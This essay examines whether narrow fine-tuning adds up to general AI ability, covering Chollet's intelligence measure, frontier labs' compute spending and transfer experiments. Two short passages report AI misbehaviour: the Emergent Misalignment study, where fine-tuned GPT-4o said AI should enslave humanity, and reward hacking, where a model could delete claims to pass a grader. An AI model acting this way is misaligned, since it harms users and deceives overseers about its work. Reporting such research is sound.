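He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. Leaving aside an average over possible courses of training, each task contributes

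value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the range. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. The last three quantities all refer to the shortest program that would do the task well enough:

- Priors are the share of the information in that program that the system has before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that training supplies and the system hasn't yet absorbed, in the same units. It can exceed 1, because a slow learner may need the same information many times.
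- Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the program that would still be missing if one had both the untrained system and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If that simplest program also passes the test, the difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the score.

Suppose two systems learn to sort a new kind of claim, for fires caused by home batteries. They start with the same knowledge and the same 200 old cases, and both then sort 90% of later claims correctly. But the first reads the cases once, while the second has to read them ten times.

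The two systems would score equally on an ordinary test. For Chollet's measure, suppose that both have a value of 1, generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.1, and that experience is 0.4 for the first system and 1.9 for the second. The second system's experience is less than ten times the first's because the later readings contain less that is new to it. The first system scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.225, so by this measure the first is four times as intelligent on this task.

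Frontier models are harder to score. One that learns the new claims from five cases might be a very efficient learner, or its pre-training data might have included thousands of similar cases. In the second case, it would score lower because its priors are larger and the generalisation difficulty is probably smaller. Chollet concedes that fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. The length of the shortest program also can't be computed in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring particular models. Chollet designed one such test, the ARC puzzles, in which each task is new and comes with only a few examples.

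*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Chollet never claimed that his definition was the only correct one. The more important point for the timing of AGI is that he measures learning, while AGI as defined here is about performance. A very slow learner that developers had somehow trained on every cognitive task would count as AGI but score poorly on Chollet's measure.

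Chollet's defenders can reply that nobody could finish that training. If developers add 400 skills a year while workplaces create 500 new tasks, the system falls further behind. Drexler would answer by automating the developers' work. Chollet distinguishes the process that acquires a skill from the resulting program, so an automated service that could build a good program for any new task would be intelligent by his definition. Drexler and Chollet therefore agree that general intelligence requires the ability to take on new tasks. Drexler expects ordinary progress in AI services to produce that ability, while Chollet thinks developers have to aim for it directly.

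Chollet's formula can't show that trained skills never add up to general ability, because it leaves out any transfer from one task to the next. For simplicity, he assumes that a system starts afresh on each task. He says the formula could be extended to systems that keep learning, and he allows that later forms of deep learning might generalise better than those of 2019. Only experiments can settle whether training on a thousand tasks makes the next one easier to learn.

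### What each theory predicts

None of these authors made predictions about today's fine-tuned models in quite this form, so the table involves some interpretation. The first row adds the premise that broad training produces broad ability.

| Theory | Transfer | Specialised against general systems | Evenness of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation overtakes hand-built knowledge (Sutton) | large from broad training with a lot of compute, small from a narrow project | specialists lead at first, then later general systems overtake them | weak areas improve as compute grows, without special work on each |
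| Many services add up (Drexler; Tomašev and colleagues) | not required, because agents can share work instead | specialists stay cheaper for most jobs, and teams of them beat a single model | each agent is uneven, but the network fills its gaps |
| Intelligence is efficient learning (Chollet) | small, and smaller the less a task resembles the training | specialists can win at any known task with enough data, but efficient learners win at new ones | strong where developers supplied data or knowledge, weak elsewhere |

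The start-up that trained its model on bookkeeping might find that the model had also become better at planning experiments. That would count against the view that trained skills don't add up to general ability, unless the experiments resembled something in the model's earlier training. A lack of improvement would not refute Sutton's theory, because one bookkeeping project is not broad training. Drexler's theory is compatible with either result, so transfer experiments are a poor test of it.

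Contests between general and specialist models are a better test of the patchwork theory. If one general model regularly beat teams of specialists at the same total cost, there would be little reason to build the teams. But a fair contest is hard to arrange, because the general model may have trained on the specialists' task too. A specialist could also win this year without contradicting Sutton's theory, which only requires that general systems overtake it later.

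A single set of uneven scores fits all three theories, but how the scores change can help distinguish them. If a model's scores in its weak subjects rise as compute increases, even where nobody has gathered special data for those subjects, that favours Sutton's theory. If they rise only after developers train the model on those subjects directly, that favours Chollet's.

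## Where the industry's compute, money and people go

Computing power is easier to trace than the money or skilled labour that goes into AI, but frontier developers rarely publish how they split it between R&D (experiments, data generation and training) and inference for customers. Outsiders have estimated the split from leaked investor documents, stock market filings and the power capacity of data centres.

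### OpenAI and Anthropic up to 2025

Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI companies and their hardware, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so R&D took about 74% of the total. Because OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips that year, its bills from cloud companies cover nearly all the computing it did for itself.

Part of the $5 billion is a guess. Press reports said OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which would put actual research spending at $2 billion. This assumption has little effect on R&D's share of OpenAI's compute spending, which would be 69% if OpenAI hadn't spread the cost at all and 77% if it had spread it over three years.

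The omission of Microsoft probably matters more. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and Epoch thinks the investor documents omit that computing. If Microsoft spent as much on it as OpenAI spent on its own inference, which is probably an overestimate, R&D would fall to 58% of the combined total. The documents also date from September 2024, so their figures for the year's last quarter were forecasts.

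In 2025, OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and other uses, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its total capacity grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents (a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip) at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. If each year's split applies to the capacity at the end of that year, R&D compute roughly tripled, from about 280,000 H100-equivalents to about 870,000, even though its share of the total fell.

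Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so R&D made up 60% of the total. The R&D figure came from The Information, a technology news site, and Epoch calculated the inference figure from the revenue and gross margin that the site reported. Anthropic's accounts later showed $7.33 billion of compute and infrastructure spending for the year, according to *Anthropic's IPO filings*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. Epoch's total of $6.8 billion was therefore about right, although the split could still be wrong.

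Epoch also examined the filings of two smaller Chinese developers. R&D took about 79% of compute spending at MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025, and about 95% at Z.ai in the first half. Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in those six months, and a developer with few customers has little inference to pay for. Z.ai's high R&D share therefore doesn't show that it is more devoted to research than OpenAI.

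### Anthropic's prospectus

The most detailed account of a frontier developer's spending is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains that this includes cloud fees, data-centre space, leased equipment and energy.

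Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the total between training, research and serving customers. The news site Tom's Hardware estimated part of the split in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* by subtraction.

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of compute | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 100% | Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | at most 27% | amount from Anthropic, share from Tom's Hardware |
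| Free access to Claude | at most $0.64 billion | at most 7% | estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | at least 66% | estimate by Tom's Hardware |

The 27% is an upper limit, presumably because the cost of serving customers includes more than compute. A year earlier the limit was 44%, and training, research and internal use took at least 52%. So the R&D share apparently grew at Anthropic while its sales multiplied, whereas at OpenAI it fell between 2024 and 2025. Two companies are too few to show an industry trend.

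"Internal use" includes work that would ordinarily count as R&D, such as Claude running an experiment for a researcher, and work that wouldn't, such as Claude drafting a letter for the sales team. The 66% is therefore a minimum for the three uses together, not for R&D alone.

Data-centre chips are also hard to classify as serving or research. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The same chip might serve customers in the afternoon and train a model overnight, so someone has to decide how to divide its cost between the two uses.

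Dollars are an uneven measure of computing too. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports, citing an amended filing, that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. About $5 billion of this went on capacity rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. If the short-term price were 50% higher, that $5 billion would buy only as much computing as $3.3 billion under a long contract, and the quarter's $9.9 billion only as much as about $8.2 billion. If Anthropic rented the more expensive capacity mainly to keep up with customer demand, serving customers would also take a larger share of its money than of its computing.

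### What R&D compute pays for

The training runs that produce released models take only a small part of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that part at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute, while the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, each spent less than $220 million over a year.

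Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' R&D spending from their stock market filings and compared it with the cost of training the models they released. They shifted the release dates by one quarter, because a developer pays for a model's training some months before anyone can use it. To price a run, they divided the operations it needed by the number a chip gets through in an hour, and multiplied by the rent:

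cost = C / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

C is the training compute in FLOP, peak speed is the most operations the chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. The insurer's 70-billion-parameter base model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The chip in Denain and Wu's calculation has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour, both inside the ranges they used, the training would take about 7.1 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. The insurer's fine-tuning run would take 47 chip-hours and cost about $94.

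Utilisation and prices vary, and developers don't always publish enough to work out C, so the percentages have wide margins of error. Hailuo 02, a video generator, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, but its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The percentages are also shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix a failed job or prepare the next one, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

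The remainder pays for experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier could skip some of this by copying what has worked for the leaders, and would then spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

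Some of this exploration, which takes up most of the R&D money, is surely foundational research, but not all of it. The laboratory from the earlier example, which trains small models to test a new architecture, would record its chips as R&D compute. So would a frontier developer that runs 200 experiments to find the best mixture of programming exercises for its next coding product. Both are exploring, since neither knows the result in advance, but only the laboratory is looking for a new method that could change how everyone builds models.

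R&D compute also includes training fairly specialised products. Epoch counted Sora Turbo, a video generator, among the models that accounted for OpenAI's 2024 spending, and estimated its training compute at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4o, the company's main general-purpose model that year, was between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sora Turbo may therefore have taken more compute to train than GPT-4o, though this is far from certain.

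Official R&D statistics would not settle how much AI work is foundational, because they leave out most of a training run that uses known methods. Some foundational research also barely appears in such figures, because a theorist studying why neural networks generalise may need little more than a salary.

OpenAI's figures give only an upper limit on how much it spent looking for new methods. If final training runs took about a tenth of the $5 billion in 2024, up to $4.5 billion could have gone into that search, though the true amount might be a small fraction of that.

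### The frontier developers' share of the world's compute

We also need to know the total supply of computing to see how much narrow applications could be taking from frontier research. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of them were running, because data centres need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in use, and if it takes six, about 12 million.

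Epoch compared these totals with the computing available to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta. OpenAI's was the easiest to estimate, since it had disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. For Anthropic, Epoch relied partly on an internal OpenAI memo that estimated Anthropic's capacity. The laboratories inside Google and Meta were the hardest, because Google rents much of its compute to outside customers and Meta uses much of its own to choose the posts and advertisements users see. Together the two companies owned about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch guessed that their frontier laboratories used roughly half of what their parent companies owned.

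The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, counting both inference and R&D. Epoch calls these figures more tentative than its usual work. Four months later, it published new central estimates for the five, which add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world total if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two quarters, so their share is probably still below half, though this is not certain.

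Epoch didn't attempt a full breakdown of the rest. It probably includes smaller language model developers, inference for open-weight models, image and sound generation, biology, robotics, and recommender systems like Meta's. Recommenders are narrow AI on a very large scale. The ones that rank posts in Instagram's feed are large transformers, the same kind of neural network as a language model.

These estimates allow a rough limit on frontier R&D. Let f be the five developers' share of the world's compute and r the share of their own compute that they devote to R&D. Frontier R&D then takes f × r of the total. With f below one half and r between one half (OpenAI in 2025) and two thirds (Anthropic in the first half of 2026), it takes less than 25% to 33%. Epoch's later estimates give a range on either side of those figures:

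| Compute in use worldwide at the end of 2025 | R&D is half of the developers' compute | R&D is two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million H100-equivalents | 19% | 26% |
| 12 million H100-equivalents | 26% | 34% |

The calculation is rough. It applies the R&D shares of two companies to all five, although no comparable figures are known for Google, Meta or xAI. It also combines chips in use at the end of 2025 with a spending split from 2026, and treats a share of spending as a share of chips. The two-thirds figure includes Anthropic's internal use, which makes it too high for R&D alone, but it is also a minimum for the category as a whole, so it isn't a true upper limit. If all five developers had divided their compute as OpenAI did in 2024, when 74% went to R&D, the limit would be 37%.

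Still, only a large error would overturn the main result that most of the world's AI compute was not used for these developers' R&D. But not all of that compute went to narrow applications. Some of it ran ChatGPT and Claude for their users, and some went to research by developers outside the five, such as DeepSeek.

The limit also helps estimate how much applications hold back frontier research. If every AI chip in the world were switched to the five developers' R&D, leaving none for recommenders, chatbots or claims sorters, the figures in the table imply that their R&D compute would grow three- to fivefold. OpenAI's total capacity grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. Applications might therefore be setting frontier research back by about a year of compute growth at OpenAI's recent pace. This is the extreme case, since it assumes that the chips would still be paid for even if AI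 earned no revenue.

The frontier developers' share is probably rising. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Actual growth may be slower, but Anthropic's compute spending has been increasing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch's *Our latest work*. As the share approaches 100%, the leading developers can't grow faster than the supply of chips, and a chip used to serve customers is more likely to be one that a frontier developer wanted.

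### People, models and users

The industry's people seem to be split differently from its chips. The exact ratio is unknown, but the people who apply frontier models almost certainly outnumber those who build them by a wide margin. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. If each of those customers had one engineer working full-time on applications of Claude, those engineers would outnumber Anthropic's entire staff by more than two to one.

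The two kinds of work also divide spending between compute and staff very differently. MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on all its staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent about two and a half times as much in the first half. At the insurer, by contrast, if three engineers spend four months on the claims sorter at $15,000 a month each, their pay comes to $180,000, while the fine-tuning run costs $94. Even if they repeat the run a hundred times, compute is only about 5% of the total cost. So if the insurer's project takes anything away from frontier research, it's much more likely to be engineers than chips.

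The number of adapted models is very large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. It traced each fine-tuned model to the one it came from and found that some base models had many descendants while others had few. The total excludes private models like the insurer's, and a student's abandoned experiment counts the same as a model with millions of users.

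A million narrow projects can use less compute than a single general one. A million fine-tuning runs the size of the insurer's would take 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within Epoch's range for training GPT-4o once. At the earlier prices they would cost about $94 million, or 2% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. This isn't an estimate of what all the projects on Hugging Face used, since many are surely larger than the insurer's and many are smaller.

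Surveys of users have a similar limitation. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and in figures available by August 2026, the share that said yes had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. A firm where one clerk uses a chatbot to tidy up emails counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt its claims department around AI. Many of the firms that say yes have probably bought a finished product without adapting it.

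These counts can show how widespread narrow work is and roughly how many people do it. They are also evidence of demand, which affects how much investors will put into the next frontier model. They can't show how much any project contributes to AGI, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

We also can't tell from a count whether the adapted models are more or less general than their parents. Laufer and colleagues did find a suggestive pattern: going down the family trees, developers' descriptions tended to change from listing many languages to listing only English. But a developer may not have listed every language a model supports, and a model labelled English-only may still work well in French.

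## Experiments on whether narrow training improves general ability

To find out whether narrow training makes a model more general, researchers test the model before and after the training. Many such experiments use mathematics as the narrow skill, because a program can check the answers and there are plenty of problems to train on. In these experiments, some models trained only on mathematics also got better at questions about science or everyday life, while others got worse.

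### How a transfer experiment works

In a transfer experiment, researchers train a copy of a model on a single domain and apply this before-and-after test. Some of the tests cover that domain, to confirm that the copy learned something. The rest cover other domains, and transfer is the change in those scores. If the start-up's bookkeeping model gained 20 points on finding errors in accounts and 4 points on contract law, the 4 points would be transfer. If its law score fell by 4 points, researchers would call the loss negative transfer, or forgetting.

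The training method matters as well as the subject. The insurer's method is called supervised fine-tuning, because the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else supplied. In RL it learns from its own attempts. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets the score

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

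Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem. Four are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn 0. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are correct, each one scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Copied answers and the model's own attempts

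In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning (RL). They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The supervised copy trained on solutions written by a larger model, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. The RL copy had to find its own solutions. Some of the scores, in per cent, were as follows.

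| Test | Original | Supervised copy | RL copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
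| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The RL copy improved on all eight tests outside mathematics, including a planning test that the table omits. The supervised copy improved nearly as much in mathematics and science but got worse on most of the other tests.

To compare many models on one scale, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index:

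TI = 100 × G(other tests) / G(mathematics tests),

where G is the average relative gain, (new score − old score) / old score, over a group of tests. An index above zero means positive transfer. For the RL copy, the average relative gain was 51.6% on the last four tests in the table, which need little reasoning, and 175.9% on four mathematics tests. The index is therefore 100 × 51.6 / 175.9 = 29.3. For the supervised copy it was −41.2.

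Relative gains give a lot of weight to tests on which the original model did badly. Most of the 51.6% comes from CoQA, where a rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 4.6. A model this size should be able to answer more than a tenth of simple questions about a passage it has just read, so the original probably gave many answers in a form that the scoring program rejected. Part of the apparent transfer may be the RL copy learning to give answers in a form the program accepts.

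Some of the forgetting may also be less serious than it looks. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell real content from made-up content, so guessing should score about 50%. The supervised copy's score of 2.3% suggests that it rarely gave a usable answer. Huan and colleagues also asked both copies to write a resignation email. The supervised copy's chosen token had a different rank in the original model at 158 positions, compared with 14 for the RL copy. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", because the copy had learned to deliberate from the mathematics solutions and did so even in an email.

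Existing models showed a similar split. All nine supervised models in the main comparison had a negative index on the tests that need little reasoning, while four of the five RL models had a positive one. In the controlled experiment, however, the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 50 times higher for the supervised copy. A lower rate might have caused less forgetting.

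Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, repeated the comparison with two smaller models, training a copy of each with RL and another with supervised learning on identical data. On five sets of general questions, RL raised nine of the ten scores. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 78.5% to 89.5% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter model's score on CommonsenseQA, which fell from 77.6% to 76.1% with RL and to 30.1% with supervised learning.

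The jump from 20.1% to 50.5% is less impressive than it looks. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. A somewhat larger model from the same family scores 77.6%, so it's hard to believe that the 4-billion-parameter model has no common sense, and RL may again have mostly taught it how to take the test.

Shi and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gains in the models' internal activity. They trained a second network, a sparse crosscoder, to describe the activity of the original, supervised and RL models using a common list of features, which are recurring patterns of activity. They picked out questions that the RL model got right and the original got wrong, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model on those questions across every task. Switching these features off made the RL model worse, and strengthening them in the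 original model made it better, even on tasks it hadn't seen.

So the original model already contained features that could improve its answers, and RL seems to have made the model use them more. That would explain how practice at mathematics can help with science questions without teaching any science. It also suggests that this kind of training will stop helping once most of the model's existing ability is in use. Some of the features might just control whether the model gives a definite answer in the expected form, which would fit the CommonsenseQA result.

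### Near and distant subjects

Results for RL look worse when the starting models have already been trained to answer questions. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight RL models with the models they were trained from, on 16 tests of mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes medicine, law and finance. It mostly excluded starting models that had only been pre-trained. On average, RL raised accuracy by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model was trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points in other domains.

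Results varied widely between models. One 7-billion-parameter programming model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points in its domain and 24 outside it. Eight of the 18 models got worse even at what they were trained to do. Without the three models that lost most outside their domains, the average loss of 3.19 points becomes a gain of about 1.3.

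The models also came from different teams with different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers. They trained three copies of it on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in programming and one in other subjects. None of the copies improved significantly overall outside its own domain. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points elsewhere.

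That loss combines two different results. The mathematics copy got better at programming but worse at the knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues think this happened because mathematics and programming both proceed by fixed logical steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence from a long document. But subjects like law and finance don't seem to help one another much. The copy trained on other subjects got worse at the knowledge-intensive tests and better at mathematics.

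An 8-billion-parameter finance model among the original 18 is the closest to the start-up's bookkeeping project. It lost 3.8 points on finance questions and 28 points elsewhere. On a test of checking claims against tables, which is fairly close to bookkeeping, its score fell from 64% to 48%. One poorly trained model isn't enough to show that finance training never transfers, but the start-up shouldn't assume that a model that is good with accounts will be good with contracts.

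Larger models don't obviously do better. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Progress in mathematics followed a regular pattern:

log L = −k × log D + E,

where L is the share of new problems the model gets wrong, D is the amount of training data, and k and E are constants for a model of a given size. In one of their fits, k is about 0.07 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.12 for the largest. Ten times as much data would then cut the smaller model's errors by about 16% and the larger model's by nearly a quarter.

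No such improvement appeared outside mathematics. Scores on programming and science questions barely changed for models of any size. Larger models, particularly those with 14 billion parameters, got worse as training went on at logic puzzles, such as those where five neighbours have different jobs and nationalities. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy practice at mathematics may damage other kinds of reasoning. But the logic test had only 200 puzzles. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a fall of 5 points could easily be chance.

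### Why the results disagree

| Study | Starting models | RL training | Result outside the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | 14 billion parameters, pre-trained only | 47,000 mathematics problems | gains on all eight tests |
| Shi and colleagues | 4 and 7 billion, pre-trained only | same data as the supervised copies | gains on nine of ten scores |
| Hu and colleagues, controlled | 1.5 billion, already trained to reason | 40,000 mathematics problems | better at programming, worse at knowledge-intensive tests |
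| Tan and colleagues | 0.5 to 72 billion, with and without instruction training | over 50,000 mathematics problems | programming and science flat, logic worse in larger models |

The starting model probably explains much of the difference. Almost any practice at answering questions will raise the scores of a model fresh from pre-training, but Hu's team started from a model that had already had this practice. Transfer is still possible when the starting model can already follow instructions. When the team repeated the mathematics training on such a model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. The gap between the two gains was about 5 points for both models.

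Tan's results count against this explanation, because his team's pre-trained-only models didn't gain outside mathematics either. One difference is that Tan and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens, while Huan and colleagues let their RL model write about 16,000 during training. A model with room for longer reasoning may learn habits, such as checking its steps, that also help with science questions. This is only a guess, because none of these studies varied length alone.

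The two studies also average their results differently. In Huan's index, a rise from 10% to 20% counts ten times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. Hu and colleagues count percentage points and give a test with 1,000 questions ten times the weight of one with 100. The same answers could look like strong transfer by the first method and almost none by the second.

Transfer also depends on how similar the subjects are, although that can't explain why Huan's model gained 15 points on science questions and Tan's models gained hardly any. RL in one subject seems to help most in similar subjects and in models that haven't yet learned how to answer, and it does less damage than supervised training on another model's solutions. The transfer is real, but much too small for training on mathematics alone to produce general ability.

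Supervised fine-tuning on claims could well make the insurer's sorter worse at other work. The effect may be smaller than in these experiments, because LoRA trains only a small correction to the model's weights and the insurer's answers are single labels rather than long solutions. Any loss doesn't matter much, since the sorter will only be used to sort claims.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

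Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task without making it more able. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

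The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, so the bad code alone didn't cause the change. The model had apparently learned something like "behave as a malicious assistant would", which applies to any conversation, rather than a fact about programming.

This is a kind of generalisation, but it doesn't bring AGI closer. Fine-tuning that leads a model to recommend poison to a bored user doesn't make the model any better at chemistry. The result confirms that the amount of fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change, which is one reason regulators have had trouble deciding when a modified model counts as a new one.

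### Simulated workplaces

Frontier developers also train on narrow tasks, but on a great many of them. They use RL environments, each with a simulated setting, a task and a program that grades the result. An environment for insurance might have a fake inbox with 50 claims, a copy of the claims software and a grader that checks which claims the model paid.

*An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain for Epoch AI, draws on interviews with 18 people at frontier developers, newer laboratories and companies that build environments. Developers began with environments for mathematics and programming, but demand has since grown quickly for environments based on office work, such as filing reports, editing spreadsheets and finding records in the sales software Salesforce. The interviewees' biggest worries included reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without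 doing the job. If the grader for the fake inbox checked only that no claims were left in it, the model could earn full marks by deleting them.

More than 35 companies sell environments, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Some hire programmers to copy the look of websites such as Uber Eats, so that a model can practise ordering a meal. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 300 copies would cost $6 million, which is little compared with the total budgets. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year.

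Using an environment costs money too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task for one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. Mechanize sells environments and would like customers to buy expensive ones, so its estimate may be high. If a developer also spent $2,400 on building each task, a building budget of $1 billion would pay for about 400,000 tasks.

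According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training until about September 2024. New RL methods for reasoning then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training could grow tenfold every four months, which would bring it level with pre-training in eight months. Epoch didn't expect such growth to last much longer than a year, because tripling post-training compute would soon mean almost tripling a model's total training compute.

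### Can many narrow skills replace learning on the job?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that all the spending on teaching models specific skills is a bad sign for anyone who expects AGI soon. He reasons that teaching models Excel in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. By AGI he means something like a system that can fully automate 95% of knowledge work, and he expects it in a decade or two.

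Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a standard problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses why human workers are valuable. A new colleague can learn how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then learn the next small task, without anyone building a training program for each. Most jobs contain many such tasks, which change from day to day.

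At the insurer, too, a frontier model might have excellent general training in claims handling but lack local facts, such as that a certain garage inflates its bills or that the fraud team is short-staffed in August. A new employee picks up such facts within weeks. The fine-tuned sorter has learned some of them from old claims, but it won't learn that a second garage has started cheating until someone retrains it.

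Patel considers two replies. The first is that developers only need enough RL to build an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make machines learn as people do. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so developers who teach that skill must expect models to remain poor at learning on the job. The second reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than teaching it separately for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but not for knowledge that only one company has.

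Patel's weakest argument is his inference from what developers buy. A developer that expected models to learn on the job within three years would still want to sell products in the meantime, including to customers who use PowerPoint. A developer unsure of the date would do the same as a precaution. Spending on office skills is therefore better evidence of what sells this year than of when developers expect AGI. Patel's point about the jobs themselves is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

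Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument to Patel in November 2025, saying that models generalise far worse than people. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career, and he thinks today's models are like the first, but even more extreme.

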